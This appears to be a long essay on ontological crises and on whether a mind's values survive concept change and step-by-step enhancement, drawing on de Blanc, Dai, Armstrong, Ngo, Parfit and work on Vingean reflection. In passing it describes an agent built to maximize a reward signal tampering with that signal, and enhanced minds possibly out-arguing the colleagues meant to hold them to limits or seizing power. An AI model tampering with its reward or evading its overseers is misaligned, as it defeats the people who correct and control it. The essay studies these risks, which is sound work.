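LessWrong's entry on ontological crises gives the example of a believer who stops believing in God. The aims she drew from her old view of life may now seem obsolete or even meaningless, so she has to rebuild them. Suppose she gave to the poor because God commanded it. She could stop giving, since she now thinks nobody commanded it. She could obey the nearest thing to God that she still believes in, perhaps her church. Or she could keep giving out of the compassion she felt before anyone taught her the commandments. Learning more about God won't help her choose, because she no longer believes God exists.

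Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and AI, doubts that this is a severe crisis. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), he points out that a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter closely resembles the same world without gods. Someone who stops believing still has neighbours who go hungry. One of Dai's readers replied with a harder case, in which someone ranks pleasing God so far above everything else that her other concerns hardly ever affect her choices. Once she stops believing, those minor concerns decide everything. Few believers are this single-minded, since most sometimes break commandments they accept. But the case suggests that a crisis is more severe the more a person's values depended on the lost concept.

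Dai's example is a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goals refer to ordinary objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its model of the world with modern particle physics, which is more accurate but contains no coins. The robot's utility function can't process a list of particles, so the robot crashes. Dai thinks human values have a similar weakness. We ordinarily think of pain as a property of a person, but physics contains neither people nor pain as basic items.

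### Translating a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a hypothetical agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it, its goal is no longer defined. The paper proposes a procedure for preventing such failures.

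Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent built only to maximize a signal may tamper with it.

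He therefore considered an agent with an old model, O₀, and a new one, O₁, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the world enters some state, and the agent receives a sensory signal. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each signal in each state.

The agent's utility function U gives a number to every old state and none to the new ones. De Blanc's solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it might count a new state s as one old state with probability 0.7 and as another with probability 0.3. The new state then gets the average of the old values,

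U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r),

with the sum running over the old states r. If those two old states were worth 10 and 0, the new state is worth 7.

De Blanc chose the map that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible. To do this he also needed a map in the other direction, from old states to new ones, written ψ here. To test a pair of maps, take a new state, translate it into old terms, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. It should match what the new model predicts directly. The same test should work starting from an old state, and translated states should lead the agent to expect the same signals. De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation to the first. The best maps minimize

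Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

with the sums running over actions. (The signal terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His displayed formula has an extra factor in each, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.) The names of the states play no part, so two states don't match merely because both models call them "the right end".

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, but then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random mappings between the old and new positions and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second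 position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

The result would have been odder if the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position. The same map would then give the new middle position a value of about 0.5, although the agent had never given any position an intermediate value. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end positions, but the new middle position is recovered only about 28 per cent of the time.

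De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models of this kind and would take too much computation for large ones. He also left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, which matters here because enhancement might give a mind new senses. His program found several different solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so a search that settled on a worse one might translate the same goal differently.

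Two readers raised further objections in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper. One asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. This matters little, because the total he minimizes treats the two models alike. The other thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions were open. That objection is more serious, because we can check an algorithm only on cases where we already know the right answer. The corridor is such a case, and *Ontological Crises* (2018) remarks that writers on the subject typically choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

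### Two Toms

For a harder case, suppose that before anyone could copy a person, Mira promised to protect her friend Tom. Her picture of the world had two relevant states, Tom alive, worth 1, and Tom dead, worth 0. Tom later becomes an emulation, whom Mira accepts as Tom, and engineers learn to run two of him at once. Both wake with his memories and then lead separate lives. Mira could value them by any of these rules:

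| Rule | No Tom | One Tom | Two Toms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters is that Tom exists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every Tom matters as much as the first | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tom has to be unique, so copying ends him | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The 0.3 is a made-up value for having two people around who resemble a lost friend.

The rules lead to different choices. Suppose the copying procedure has a 60 per cent chance of producing two Toms and a 40 per cent chance of leaving none. Leaving Tom alone is worth 1. Copying him is worth 0.6 if only his existence matters, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if every Tom matters, and 0.18 if he has to be unique. Mira would allow the copying only if every Tom matters.

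But the rules agree on every case that could arise before copying was possible. They even agree on every gamble, since a 70 per cent chance of saving Tom's life is worth 0.7 under all of them. No one could tell from a complete record of Mira's earlier choices about Tom which rule she had been following, because she hadn't been following any particular one. Any other number in the last column would fit her choices just as well.

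De Blanc's procedure would give an answer, but for a poor reason. It treats the new state as a mixture of "Tom alive", worth 1, and "Tom dead", worth 0, so the value of two Toms is an average that can't exceed 1. This rules out counting every Tom, whatever Mira cares about. The procedure would probably give two Toms a value close to 1, because a world with two Toms behaves more like one where he is alive than one where he is dead. For example, someone still answers when Mira calls his name. That likeness has no obvious bearing on whether the second Tom matters to her.

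Mira's reasons are more helpful. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that a utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Mira's 1 and 0 leave out the same kind of information. If she protected Tom because the world would be duller without his jokes, one Tom may be enough. If she did it for his sake, because he wanted to live, then both Toms want to live and both seem to matter. Engineers who hope to preserve her values should therefore record her reasons as well as her choices. But she may have had both reasons and never needed to decide between them, in which case her old values don't determine whether one Tom is enough.

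Similar questions would arise for public values. Another of Dai's readers expected uploading to cause many ontological crises, for example among people who want to give everyone's views equal weight. If a voter makes a thousand copies of himself, it is unclear whether that principle gives him one vote or a thousand.

### Whether brains have such crises

Whether a mind has an ontological crisis depends partly on how it works. De Blanc's agent replaces one model with another. An agent with a fixed prior never does this, because it starts with a probability for every hypothesis it will ever consider. Evidence changes those probabilities, but the hypotheses all use the same terms, so the agent's utility function always applies.

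If such an agent can think only in terms of classical particles, it might become more and more confused as it observes quantum experiments. If its hypotheses were rich enough, it might instead explain the results by supposing that a vast classical machine was calculating them. Its goal would still be well defined, but if it wanted certain particles to move quickly, it might now care about particles inside the imaginary machine. A fixed prior thus guarantees that the goal applies to something, but that may not be what the builders meant. It also does not avoid the problem of Tom, because if the agent's hypotheses include worlds with two Toms, its builders have to give those worlds a value at the start.

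Human brains do not obviously work in either way. People learn new concepts after childhood, but they seldom discard the old ones. Dai suggests that we keep our everyday picture of selves, other people and things, and add rules for when to consult physics. One of his readers gave the example of apples, which were no harder to eat after learning what they are made of. Keeping the everyday picture lets people benefit from physics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

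An accurate emulation would inherit this arrangement, but an enhanced one might not keep it. If Mira became able to think about people as computations all day, her everyday picture might fade. If her feelings respond only to that picture, they might fade too. Dai also doubts that the arrangement could work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds. Emulation would make some of this possible even if nobody's intelligence changed.

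Brains also differ from de Blanc's agent in how they hold values. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is spread across much of the mind rather than contained in one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who sees an old friend again may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades because nothing draws them back into their former ways of being together. If this is right, losing a concept might harm a value less than de Blanc's model implies, because much of the value lies elsewhere, but the damage would also be harder to repair. Engineers could attach Mira's old warmth to a new concept of Tom and still fail to restore her habit of noticing when he is in trouble.

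### Keeping a value when its object turns out to have parts

Dai is unsure whether there is a good way to translate human values from our everyday picture of the world into the terms of physics. Evolution assembled that picture piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to do this. Many people would reject an arbitrary translation, and Dai thinks nihilism, the view that nothing matters, deserves more attention than it gets. He also hopes someone might find a general procedure for moving between ontologies, which could solve several ethical problems at once.

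Eliezer Yudkowsky is more confident. His default rule, set out in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should feel about the second thing as we felt about the first. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair because heat is not a basic ingredient of physics. Yudkowsky would tell them that heat is real and that they have learned what it consists of. If picturing the particles leaves them unmoved, he thinks they should practise picturing the particles and the warmth together.

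This is a recommendation about what to value, and a person can reject it without being inconsistent. Someone confused by the discovery could erase her love of warmth or transfer it to the moving particles. Either way, she would then be consistent and would not want to change back. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the intuitions she has while still confused, when ending up with no values seems a poor way to resolve the confusion. The appeal is persuasive for heat, where the new concept closely matches the old one.

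A partial match between old and new concepts is less decisive. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with that of a fireplace, physics would show that the two are different things, and people would have to decide whether both still mattered. Tom presents the same difficulty. Arbital suggests asking what we would have thought if we had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told us to be upset by them. A child who grew up knowing what heat is would probably still enjoy warm summers. A child who grew up among copied people would also take some rule about copies for granted, but which rule might depend on whether her neighbours treated copies as siblings or as spares.

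Sometimes the old value rests on a factual mistake. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric made warmth good would gain nothing by looking for the most similar fluid. Arbital recommends starting again from the feeling she had before she accepted the theory. For the believer, this means returning to her compassion, which seems better than obeying a substitute for God.

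Going back too far can mean losing values worth keeping. Christian theology helped produce the movement against slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. A person who discarded every moral conclusion she had reached through a false belief might discard equal rights too. Arbital leaves open which principles to keep. We might keep any principle that carries over without an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or carry over only our untaught feelings. Two teams of engineers could therefore both claim to have rescued Mira's values, even if one kept her principle about promises and the other kept only the sympathies behind it.

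Protecting an old concept that never fitted well can also be dangerous. Jan Kulveit's *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (2025) argues that AI systems need not identify with a single running instance, or age and die as humans do, but may come to think of themselves this way because people shape them in their own image. If the idea of a single self fits copyable minds badly, then by insisting that only one Tom is real, Mira could harm both of the people she used that idea to care about.

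### When one concept becomes several

Stuart Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. It happens when a mind moves to a more detailed model and an old concept can be extended to it in several ways. In one of his examples, a classifier learns to tell red cubes from blue eggs. It might be responding to colour or to shape, and both rules give the same answers until a red egg appears.

A more detailed model doesn't always cause trouble. If some of the cubes turn out to be purplish red, the two rules still give the same results, because cubes remain the only reddish things. Mira's concept of Tom would also cause no trouble if nobody ever copied him. Armstrong therefore recommends working on the step from one imperfect model to the next, rather than looking for values that cover every conceivable world. People may never need to answer some questions, because they can choose not to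 create the situations that raise them.

Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives a human example, a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. His loyalties were compatible while Croatia belonged to a communist Yugoslavia. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, he could no longer be loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia, and his conduct in the 1980s might not have shown which mattered more to him. Although the world changed here rather than his understanding of it, the example still supports Armstrong's point, because his old values didn't cover the new situation. Older moral concepts such as honour can divide in the same way. A man who once thought honour vital may later distinguish his integrity from his reputation and find that he has to give up one to keep the other.

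Armstrong proposes that an AI should become cautious where reasonable continuations of its goal disagree, and should ask people what they want in those cases. The enhanced Mira could similarly consult an unenhanced copy of herself before she applies her promise to two Toms. This works if the copy already has a preference that nobody had asked about. Armstrong distinguishes such preferences from those that are fundamentally undefined. If Mira's preference was undefined, asking the copy would only prompt a new decision.

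Some concepts may be more likely than others to survive a change of model. W. V. Quine pointed out that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while having very different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee a translation between the internal concepts of such models, and proves that the guarantee tolerates some error. If "person" and "pain" met these conditions, the enhanced Mira could still find people and pain in her new picture of the world. That would help a mind in the position of Dai's robot, which could no longer find any coins. It would help less with Tom, because the original and the enhanced Mira might agree on how many Toms there are without agreeing on what a second one is worth.

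### When many values merge into one

Greater understanding may also change values by making them simpler. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this *value systematization* in a 2023 essay. A mind systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of simpler, broader values. Physicists similarly systematized their beliefs when they recognized Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example for values is utilitarianism, whose followers start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare.

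According to Ngo, a mind replacing the concepts behind its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, or preserving its existing values and goals. Utilitarians accept many conclusions that others find repugnant because they care much more about simplicity. Someone who gradually extends her concern from her family to strangers gives up less of what she already values.

A mind that liked simplicity would probably count every Tom, since "protect anyone who wants to live" needs no clause about copies. But the comparison with physics is weakest here. Astronomers could test relativity by observing cases where its predictions differed from Newton's. Mira can ask whether counting both Toms fits her other feelings, but she can't check it against an observation unless there are moral facts that she can somehow detect.

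Systematization could also explain her broken promises. The enhanced Mira may have come to see keeping her word, giving to the poor and protecting Tom as ways of preventing suffering. She would still keep most of her promises. As Ngo notes, a mind can keep most of its goals during this process while changing which ones it holds for their own sake.

So a high rate of agreement between old and new judgments is weak evidence that a value has been preserved. Suppose Mira's new principle matches 97 of 100 judgments that the original Mira made about promises. The three exceptions may be the only cases in which keeping a promise did more harm than good. If so, they are the only cases that could show whether the original Mira valued promises in themselves, and the new principle contradicts her judgment in all three. They can't then be dismissed as errors, the way a scientist with a good theory might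 dismiss three measurements that don't fit.

Greater understanding does not always lead to broader values. Ngo describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which someone who cares about doing good in general comes to care mostly about a particular cause. People also don't systematize everything, and feel little need for a theory that unifies their tastes in food. Ngo expects that even a superintelligent AI would use concepts at many levels, much as people do, so "human flourishing" might remain fairly simple for it to represent. This is some reason to think a capable mind would rarely face a crisis as complete as the change-collecting robot's, though partial splits like Tom's could still be common.

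### What the criteria can still require

The criterion of unchanged dispositions is the hardest to apply after a change of concepts. Its refined version requires a fixed utility function, but the old function assigns numbers to states that don't exist in the new picture. We could require the new function to agree with the old one wherever the old states still make sense, but all the rules for two Toms would meet that requirement. If a concept turns out to refer to nothing, as "pleasing God" does for the former believer, there are no old cases left to compare, so the requirement rules nothing out.

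We can't choose between translations by asking whether the enhanced mind approves of its values, because a mind that had erased its love of warmth would be as content as one that had attached that love to particles. Asking the original mind for its approval in advance may be more useful, if someone can explain the new concepts to it. Copying is easy to explain, so the original Mira could have decided what to do about two Toms if someone had asked her beforehand.

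Under the criterion of a legitimate route, learning that copying is possible gives Mira a good reason to reconsider her promise. But that fact alone doesn't favour any of the rules. She might choose one because it fits her reasons for protecting Tom, because it is simple, or because an engineer steered her towards it. The criterion can exclude the engineer's influence, but it doesn't determine whether her old reasons should count for more than her preference for simplicity.

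Idealized extrapolation needs a standard for translating between concepts as well as a standard for good reasoning, because the improved self thinks in new concepts but has to advise a mind that thinks in old ones. Nobody can predict its advice without first deciding whether it will carry over the original self's principles or only the feelings behind them.

Fidelity to moral truth seems better protected, because a mind that aims to value what is really good can keep that aim while its other concepts change. If there is a fact about how much a second Tom matters, the mind can try to discover it. But Arbital warns that "right" may itself be a concept that needs rescuing. If the enhanced Mira stopped believing that rightness is a basic property of the world, she would have to decide what her wish to do the right thing now required, much as the believer had to decide what to do about the commandments.

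Unlike most values, Mira's promise to Tom involves another person who can say what he took it to mean. Arbital describes aliens who have always obeyed a Hive Queen because they thought she knew everything. When they begin to doubt this, they will probably ask her what to do. Mira could similarly ask Tom, before anyone copies him, whether he wants her promise to cover both people who will wake up. Since she made the promise to him, his answer would largely settle what she owes. If he said no, she would still have to work out how much she cared about the second person.

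## Whether many small approved steps add up to preserved values

The original Mira could understand the idea of two Toms, but a radically enhanced mind is much harder to explain to her. Engineers might avoid this problem by enhancing her a little at a time. After each enhancement, the new mind gets used to its abilities, and then the engineers describe the next change. They go ahead if the mind approves and stop if it objects. Twenty small enhancements might change Mira as much as one large one would have, but each mind that approved would be judging a mind much like itself.

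Approving enhancement in small steps goes further than Blackford's advice to enhance moderately and then reassess, because the steps continue for as long as each mind approves. It also avoids the worst fault of advance approval, which requires the original person to judge a mind she can't understand. But each mind approves only its own successor, and nobody has compared the last mind with the original.

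### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit (1971) drew a useful distinction in *Personal Identity*, though he was writing about survival rather than values. He imagined creatures that reproduce by splitting in two. Each half begins with the memories, plans and character of the whole, so a creature is as close to its immediate offspring as a person is to herself tomorrow. Over the generations, memories fade, new ambitions replace old ones and characters slowly change. Parfit thought the first creature would be as distant from a remote descendant as he was from his great-great-grandson.

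Parfit called the direct links between two selves psychological connectedness. A later self may remember what an earlier one did, carry out its plans or still have its traits. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it can weaken along a chain of selves until little is left. At 40, someone may remember most of her life at 20, and at 60 most of her life at 40, yet at 60 remember little of being 20. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping links, so it holds between the first and last selves however long the chain is. Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more in survival than continuity does, though he admitted he had not fully argued for this in the case of ordinary human lives.

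The same distinction applies to values. Suppose the original Mira would break a promise only to save a life. Her successor would also break one to prevent a serious injury, the next mind to prevent a minor one, and the twentieth to save itself an hour's work. Each mind thinks its predecessor was slightly rigid. The twentieth mind's attitude to promises is continuous with the original's, but hardly connected to it.

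Keeping the same values requires connectedness, meaning that the enhanced mind still cares about what the original cared about. Approval at each step is useful evidence of continuity because it makes a sudden break less likely, but gradual changes can still replace all of a mind's values.

### What twenty steps can lose

Suppose the original has 100 commitments that matter to her equally, and each step destroys 5 per cent of those that remain. She has 95 left after the first step, about 60 after the tenth and about 36 after the twentieth, since

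0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Each mind in the series loses at most one in twenty of its old commitments. If each mind also gains new commitments as fast as it loses old ones, the twentieth mind still has 100 commitments and may not feel that anything is missing.

This calculation assumes that every surviving commitment runs the same independent risk at every step. If only five of the 100 commitments are fragile, the first step may destroy all five and later steps none, leaving 95. If each step instead destroys a different five, none are left after 20 steps. Losses could also speed up, because a mind that cares less about keeping its values will guard the remaining ones less carefully. Or a later mind might notice a loss and repair it, if it still wants the old commitment back.

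Smaller steps don't by themselves prevent the loss of values. A hundred steps that each lose 1 per cent of a mind's commitments leave about 37 per cent, almost the same as ten steps that each lose 10 per cent. Smaller steps help if they make each judgment accurate enough to reduce the total loss. To keep 90 per cent of the commitments over twenty steps, each step would have to keep about 99.5 per cent, and the mind checking it would have to notice the loss of one commitment in 200.

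A commitment counts as lost here only if the original had no reason to give it up. If she dropped some of the 64 because she found mistakes in them, the count overstates the damage.

A system can gradually decline even if it never changes its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that improve themselves, shows that a system's true score can fall because its objective differs from the proxy, or measurable stand-in, used for it. Suppose Mira approves each step because it raises her score on a test of sympathy. She could get better at the test each time while becoming less sympathetic, without ever deciding to care less about anyone.

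### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes steps that all push in one direction. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Someone then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because with 99 per cent of his reluctance he would still be unlikely to kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity.

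The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the original's reluctance to murder, and dropping to 90 per cent doesn't seem so terrible to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5 per cent less reluctant to murder than himself, the process ends with a Gandhi who kills everyone he meets.

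Each of these Gandhis correctly foresees what the next pill will do and judges it by the values he has at the time, so greater intelligence would not help them if they still considered only that pill. A Gandhi who judged the whole series by his present values would see the danger and refuse the first pill unless he could make sure he would stop. The engineers could likewise ask each Mira whether she accepts the next mind and everything that mind will go on to approve, but then she would again have to judge remote minds that she can't understand.

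Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse even the first million. He proposes fixing a limit in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted his own oath, he could give a friend the things he prizes most, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but Gandhi has to be able to hold himself to it, because at 95 per cent he would be eager to swear a new oath to stop at 90.

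An oath would be a poor safeguard for Mira, because enhancement might weaken her respect for promises. She would do better to rely on someone like Gandhi's friend. Her colleagues could control the equipment that each step requires and refuse to go beyond the limit she chose. This works only while they can resist the enhanced mind's arguments and ingenuity, so the limit has to come early. Her limit is also harder to set than Gandhi's, because his pills come with percentages. She might define it by conduct, for example by telling her colleagues to stop if a new mind would break a promise just to save itself trouble.

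### Trusting a stronger successor

A mind that has kept all its values can still approve a bad step, because it is judging a better reasoner than itself. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The agent can't predict everything such a version will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its chess moves. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, the programmers concluded from how Deep Blue searched through possible games that it was trying to win. The agent needs a similarly general reason to trust its successor.

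Logicians can state the difficulty exactly for an agent that acts only after proving that an action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a faster successor that uses the same rules of proof. It would like to argue that the successor will do only what it proves safe, that whatever it proves safe is safe, and that building it is therefore safe. The second step requires the agent to prove that its own rules of proof are reliable. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can therefore vouch only for actions it has checked itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner.

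If the agent adds a rule that its own proofs are always right, it becomes inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes, an agent can therefore formally trust only a successor with strictly weaker rules of proof. In a long chain, each successor would need weaker rules than the one before, although enhancement is supposed to make minds better at reasoning.

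*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two partial solutions, both ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. But trusting successors too easily creates another problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. An agent puts off a task because it trusts its future self to do it, the future self does the same, and the task never gets done. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats full certification of a successor as impossible, and proposes instead approximate trust over a limited period.

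People don't reason only by formal proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out Mira trusting her successor. But if her trust is only approximate, the risks accumulate. An emulation might make a billion small changes to itself. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through them all safely, it could accept a risk of only about one in ten billion at each change, and ordinary judgment is far less reliable than that. A mind could reduce the risk by placing parts of itself, such as its emotional responses, off limits, or by approving only changes simple enough to check directly. Either rule might exclude the enhancements that would help it most.

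### The dispute over modest enhancement

How much this matters in practice depends on how much enhancement is needed. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhancing people's intelligence would not create a major alignment problem, meaning serious difficulty in getting them to want what is good for everyone else. They have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who could work out how to make superintelligent AI safe. These researchers would have much the same brain structure and emotions as the rest of us, and they would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

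Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement should be slow, and that the people enhanced should be visibly altruistic at the start and work in an institution with good incentives. Even under these conditions, they think it reasonable to worry that those people might try to seize power. Their case depends mainly on enhancement taking few steps. If each step keeps 95 per cent of a person's values, two steps keep about 90 per cent, so a short series may be acceptable where a long one is not. They also point out that the smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, but this is weaker evidence about people smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

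Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also supports human enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists ways it could make an AI catastrophe more likely, though he does not believe all of them. Enhancement might directly affect people's interests or values. Society might be worse at teaching its values to very unusual minds, and at noticing when they are lying or mistaken. Enhancement could also make people more capable without making them wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

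Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people is largely unworkable and ethically fraught. If he is right, a society that allows enhancement can't rely on Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the people being enhanced are altruistic at the start. A particular institution could still choose whom to employ.

He also treats value drift as a drawback that varies by method, and he rated it highest for emulation in a table of made-up numbers. A person with altered genes still has a human childhood, a body and natural feelings for others. Her skull size limits how far she can be enhanced, and she can't rewrite how her own neurons behave. Emulation makes Mira easiest to copy, but it might also remove all these limits, which would make her easiest to change.

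Others are more pessimistic and think enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Their worry applies most clearly to a plan to produce millions of people far more intelligent than anyone alive by selecting embryos over many generations. Humans want power and status, and power often corrupts them. Intelligent people can also plan betrayals, and nobody can read their thoughts as engineers can partly read an AI's. Engineers can copy an AI, change it and restore an earlier version, but it would take about twenty years to learn how an altered child turned out. Each child would also be different, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next.

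Starting with humans would not guarantee good values later. Many people in earlier societies would have seen today's values as a decline, and the values of enhanced people might move just as far from ours. On this view, human morality comes largely from culture and language, so brains have no special advantage, and an AI trained on human writing may learn morality too.

These are good reasons to doubt that a large population of enhanced people would be safe, but weaker reasons to doubt the safety of enhancing a few adults slightly. Control over AI also helps only if engineers can tell when something has gone wrong and know what to change. Some of the objections concern bad values rather than lost ones. A ruthless woman who is still ruthless after enhancement has kept her values, though nobody should give her more power. Emulation would answer the objections that people can't be copied or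 restored, so Mira would be easier to correct than an enhanced biological person, even if she were more likely to drift.

### The last mind or the first as judge

Because Mira is an emulation, her colleagues could keep a paused copy of the original and wake her before each step. They could ask her to judge the proposed mind, as well as the mind just before it.

Suppose a rule forbids any step that would leave fewer than 90 of the original mind's 100 commitments. If each step destroys 5 per cent of the commitments that remain, the rule permits two steps and forbids the third, which would leave about 86. A rule that compared each mind only with the previous one, and allowed a 5 per cent loss, would permit every step.

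Under the stricter rule, Mira loses whatever she would have gained from the other eighteen steps. The rule can also preserve her mistakes. If the third step would have freed her from a prejudice the original Mira could not recognize, stopping there would be a false fail. Judging by the most recent mind makes such improvements easier to accept, but it also leads to more false passes as small losses build up.

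The twentieth mind might object to a limit the original set so long ago. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that a person's past commitments bind her less when she is only weakly connected to the self who made them. This objection is hard to combine with a claim to have kept the original's values, since Parfit counted lasting traits of character among those connections. Mira's colleagues also have their own reason to enforce the limit, because they agreed to give her more power on that condition.

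The intermediate minds could help the original understand what she is judging. The twentieth could explain itself to the nineteenth, which could pass the explanation to the eighteenth, and so on back to her. But explanations can degrade along the way, just as values can. If each retelling keeps 95 per cent of what matters, only about 36 per cent reaches the original after twenty retellings. Each mind may also be tempted to present its own changes favourably.

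Mira's colleagues could reduce these problems by having the latest mind judge matters that require its new abilities and the original judge matters she already understands, such as what it means to let down someone who relied on her word. If the original objected, the process would stop unless the latest mind could show her an error that she recognized as one. That caution suits an augmentation project, but a patient whose failing memory is being strengthened over twenty sessions might reasonably let her latest self decide whether to go on.

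## What studies of changed people show

There is no radically enhanced person to study, so the closest evidence comes from research that followed children of different abilities into adulthood, and from patients whose treatment changed how they thought or behaved. Psychologists have also asked observers whether someone who has changed is still the same person, which is the kind of judgment Mira's colleagues have to make.

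### Intelligence and liberal attitudes

In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale used a long-running study of people born in Britain in 1970 to compare the general intelligence of 7,070 of them at age 10 with their social attitudes at age 30. General intelligence is what different mental tests measure in common. People who opposed racism also tended to support working women, hold liberal social views and trust the democratic system, so the researchers treated these attitudes as signs of one underlying trait. Higher intelligence in childhood was strongly linked to more of this trait in adulthood, for both men and women. Educational qualifications explained part of the link, and occupational class explained none of it. In *Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood*, also from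 2008, they linked childhood intelligence in the same cohort to whether and how people voted.

The sample was large and representative, and the children took the tests twenty years before the attitude survey, so their adult attitudes can't have produced their scores. But the researchers compared different people with one another, not the same people before and after a gain in ability, and the two comparisons can have different results. Suppose half of all children grow up in homes full of books, where the average score is 110 and 70 per cent become liberal adults. The other half grow up in homes without books, where the average is 90 and 40 per cent become liberal. High scorers as a whole would be more liberal than low scorers, even if the brightest child in each home were no more liberal than her brothers and sisters and raising a child's score had no effect on her politics.

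Siblings share a home, so comparing them removes much of this difficulty. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Tobias Edwards and colleagues, 2024) compared siblings in more than 300 biological and adoptive families. The more intelligent sibling tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, even after adjustment for socioeconomic differences. This is better evidence that ability itself affects attitudes.

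The sibling comparison is still weak evidence about enhancing an adult. A brighter sibling is brighter throughout her childhood, so she may read different books, attend different classes and make different friends while her values are forming. Mira's values had already formed when she gained her new ability, which is also far outside the range that anyone has tested.

The effect of ability may also depend on what a society teaches its able children. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, which compares British siblings' attitudes between 1994 and 2020, differs from earlier British studies in its conclusions about the effect of university. Those studies mostly covered people who graduated before 2000. One possible reason is that universities changed as they expanded in the 1990s and took in new kinds of student. If education explains some of the link between intelligence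 and liberalism, bright children who went to very different universities might develop very different views.

Even a proven effect on attitudes would not show whether people's final values had changed. For example, a man might stop objecting to working mothers because he learns that their jobs do not harm their children. He would answer the survey differently at 30 than at 20, but he would care about children just as much.

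### A patient who chose mania

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a small region of the brain. Doctors can later adjust the current or switch it off. The treatment relieves the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and occasionally changes how a patient behaves.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues described one such patient in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after his operation, a 62-year-old man entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. Adjusting the current restored his normal mood and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms then left him bedridden. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could either live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden,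 or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

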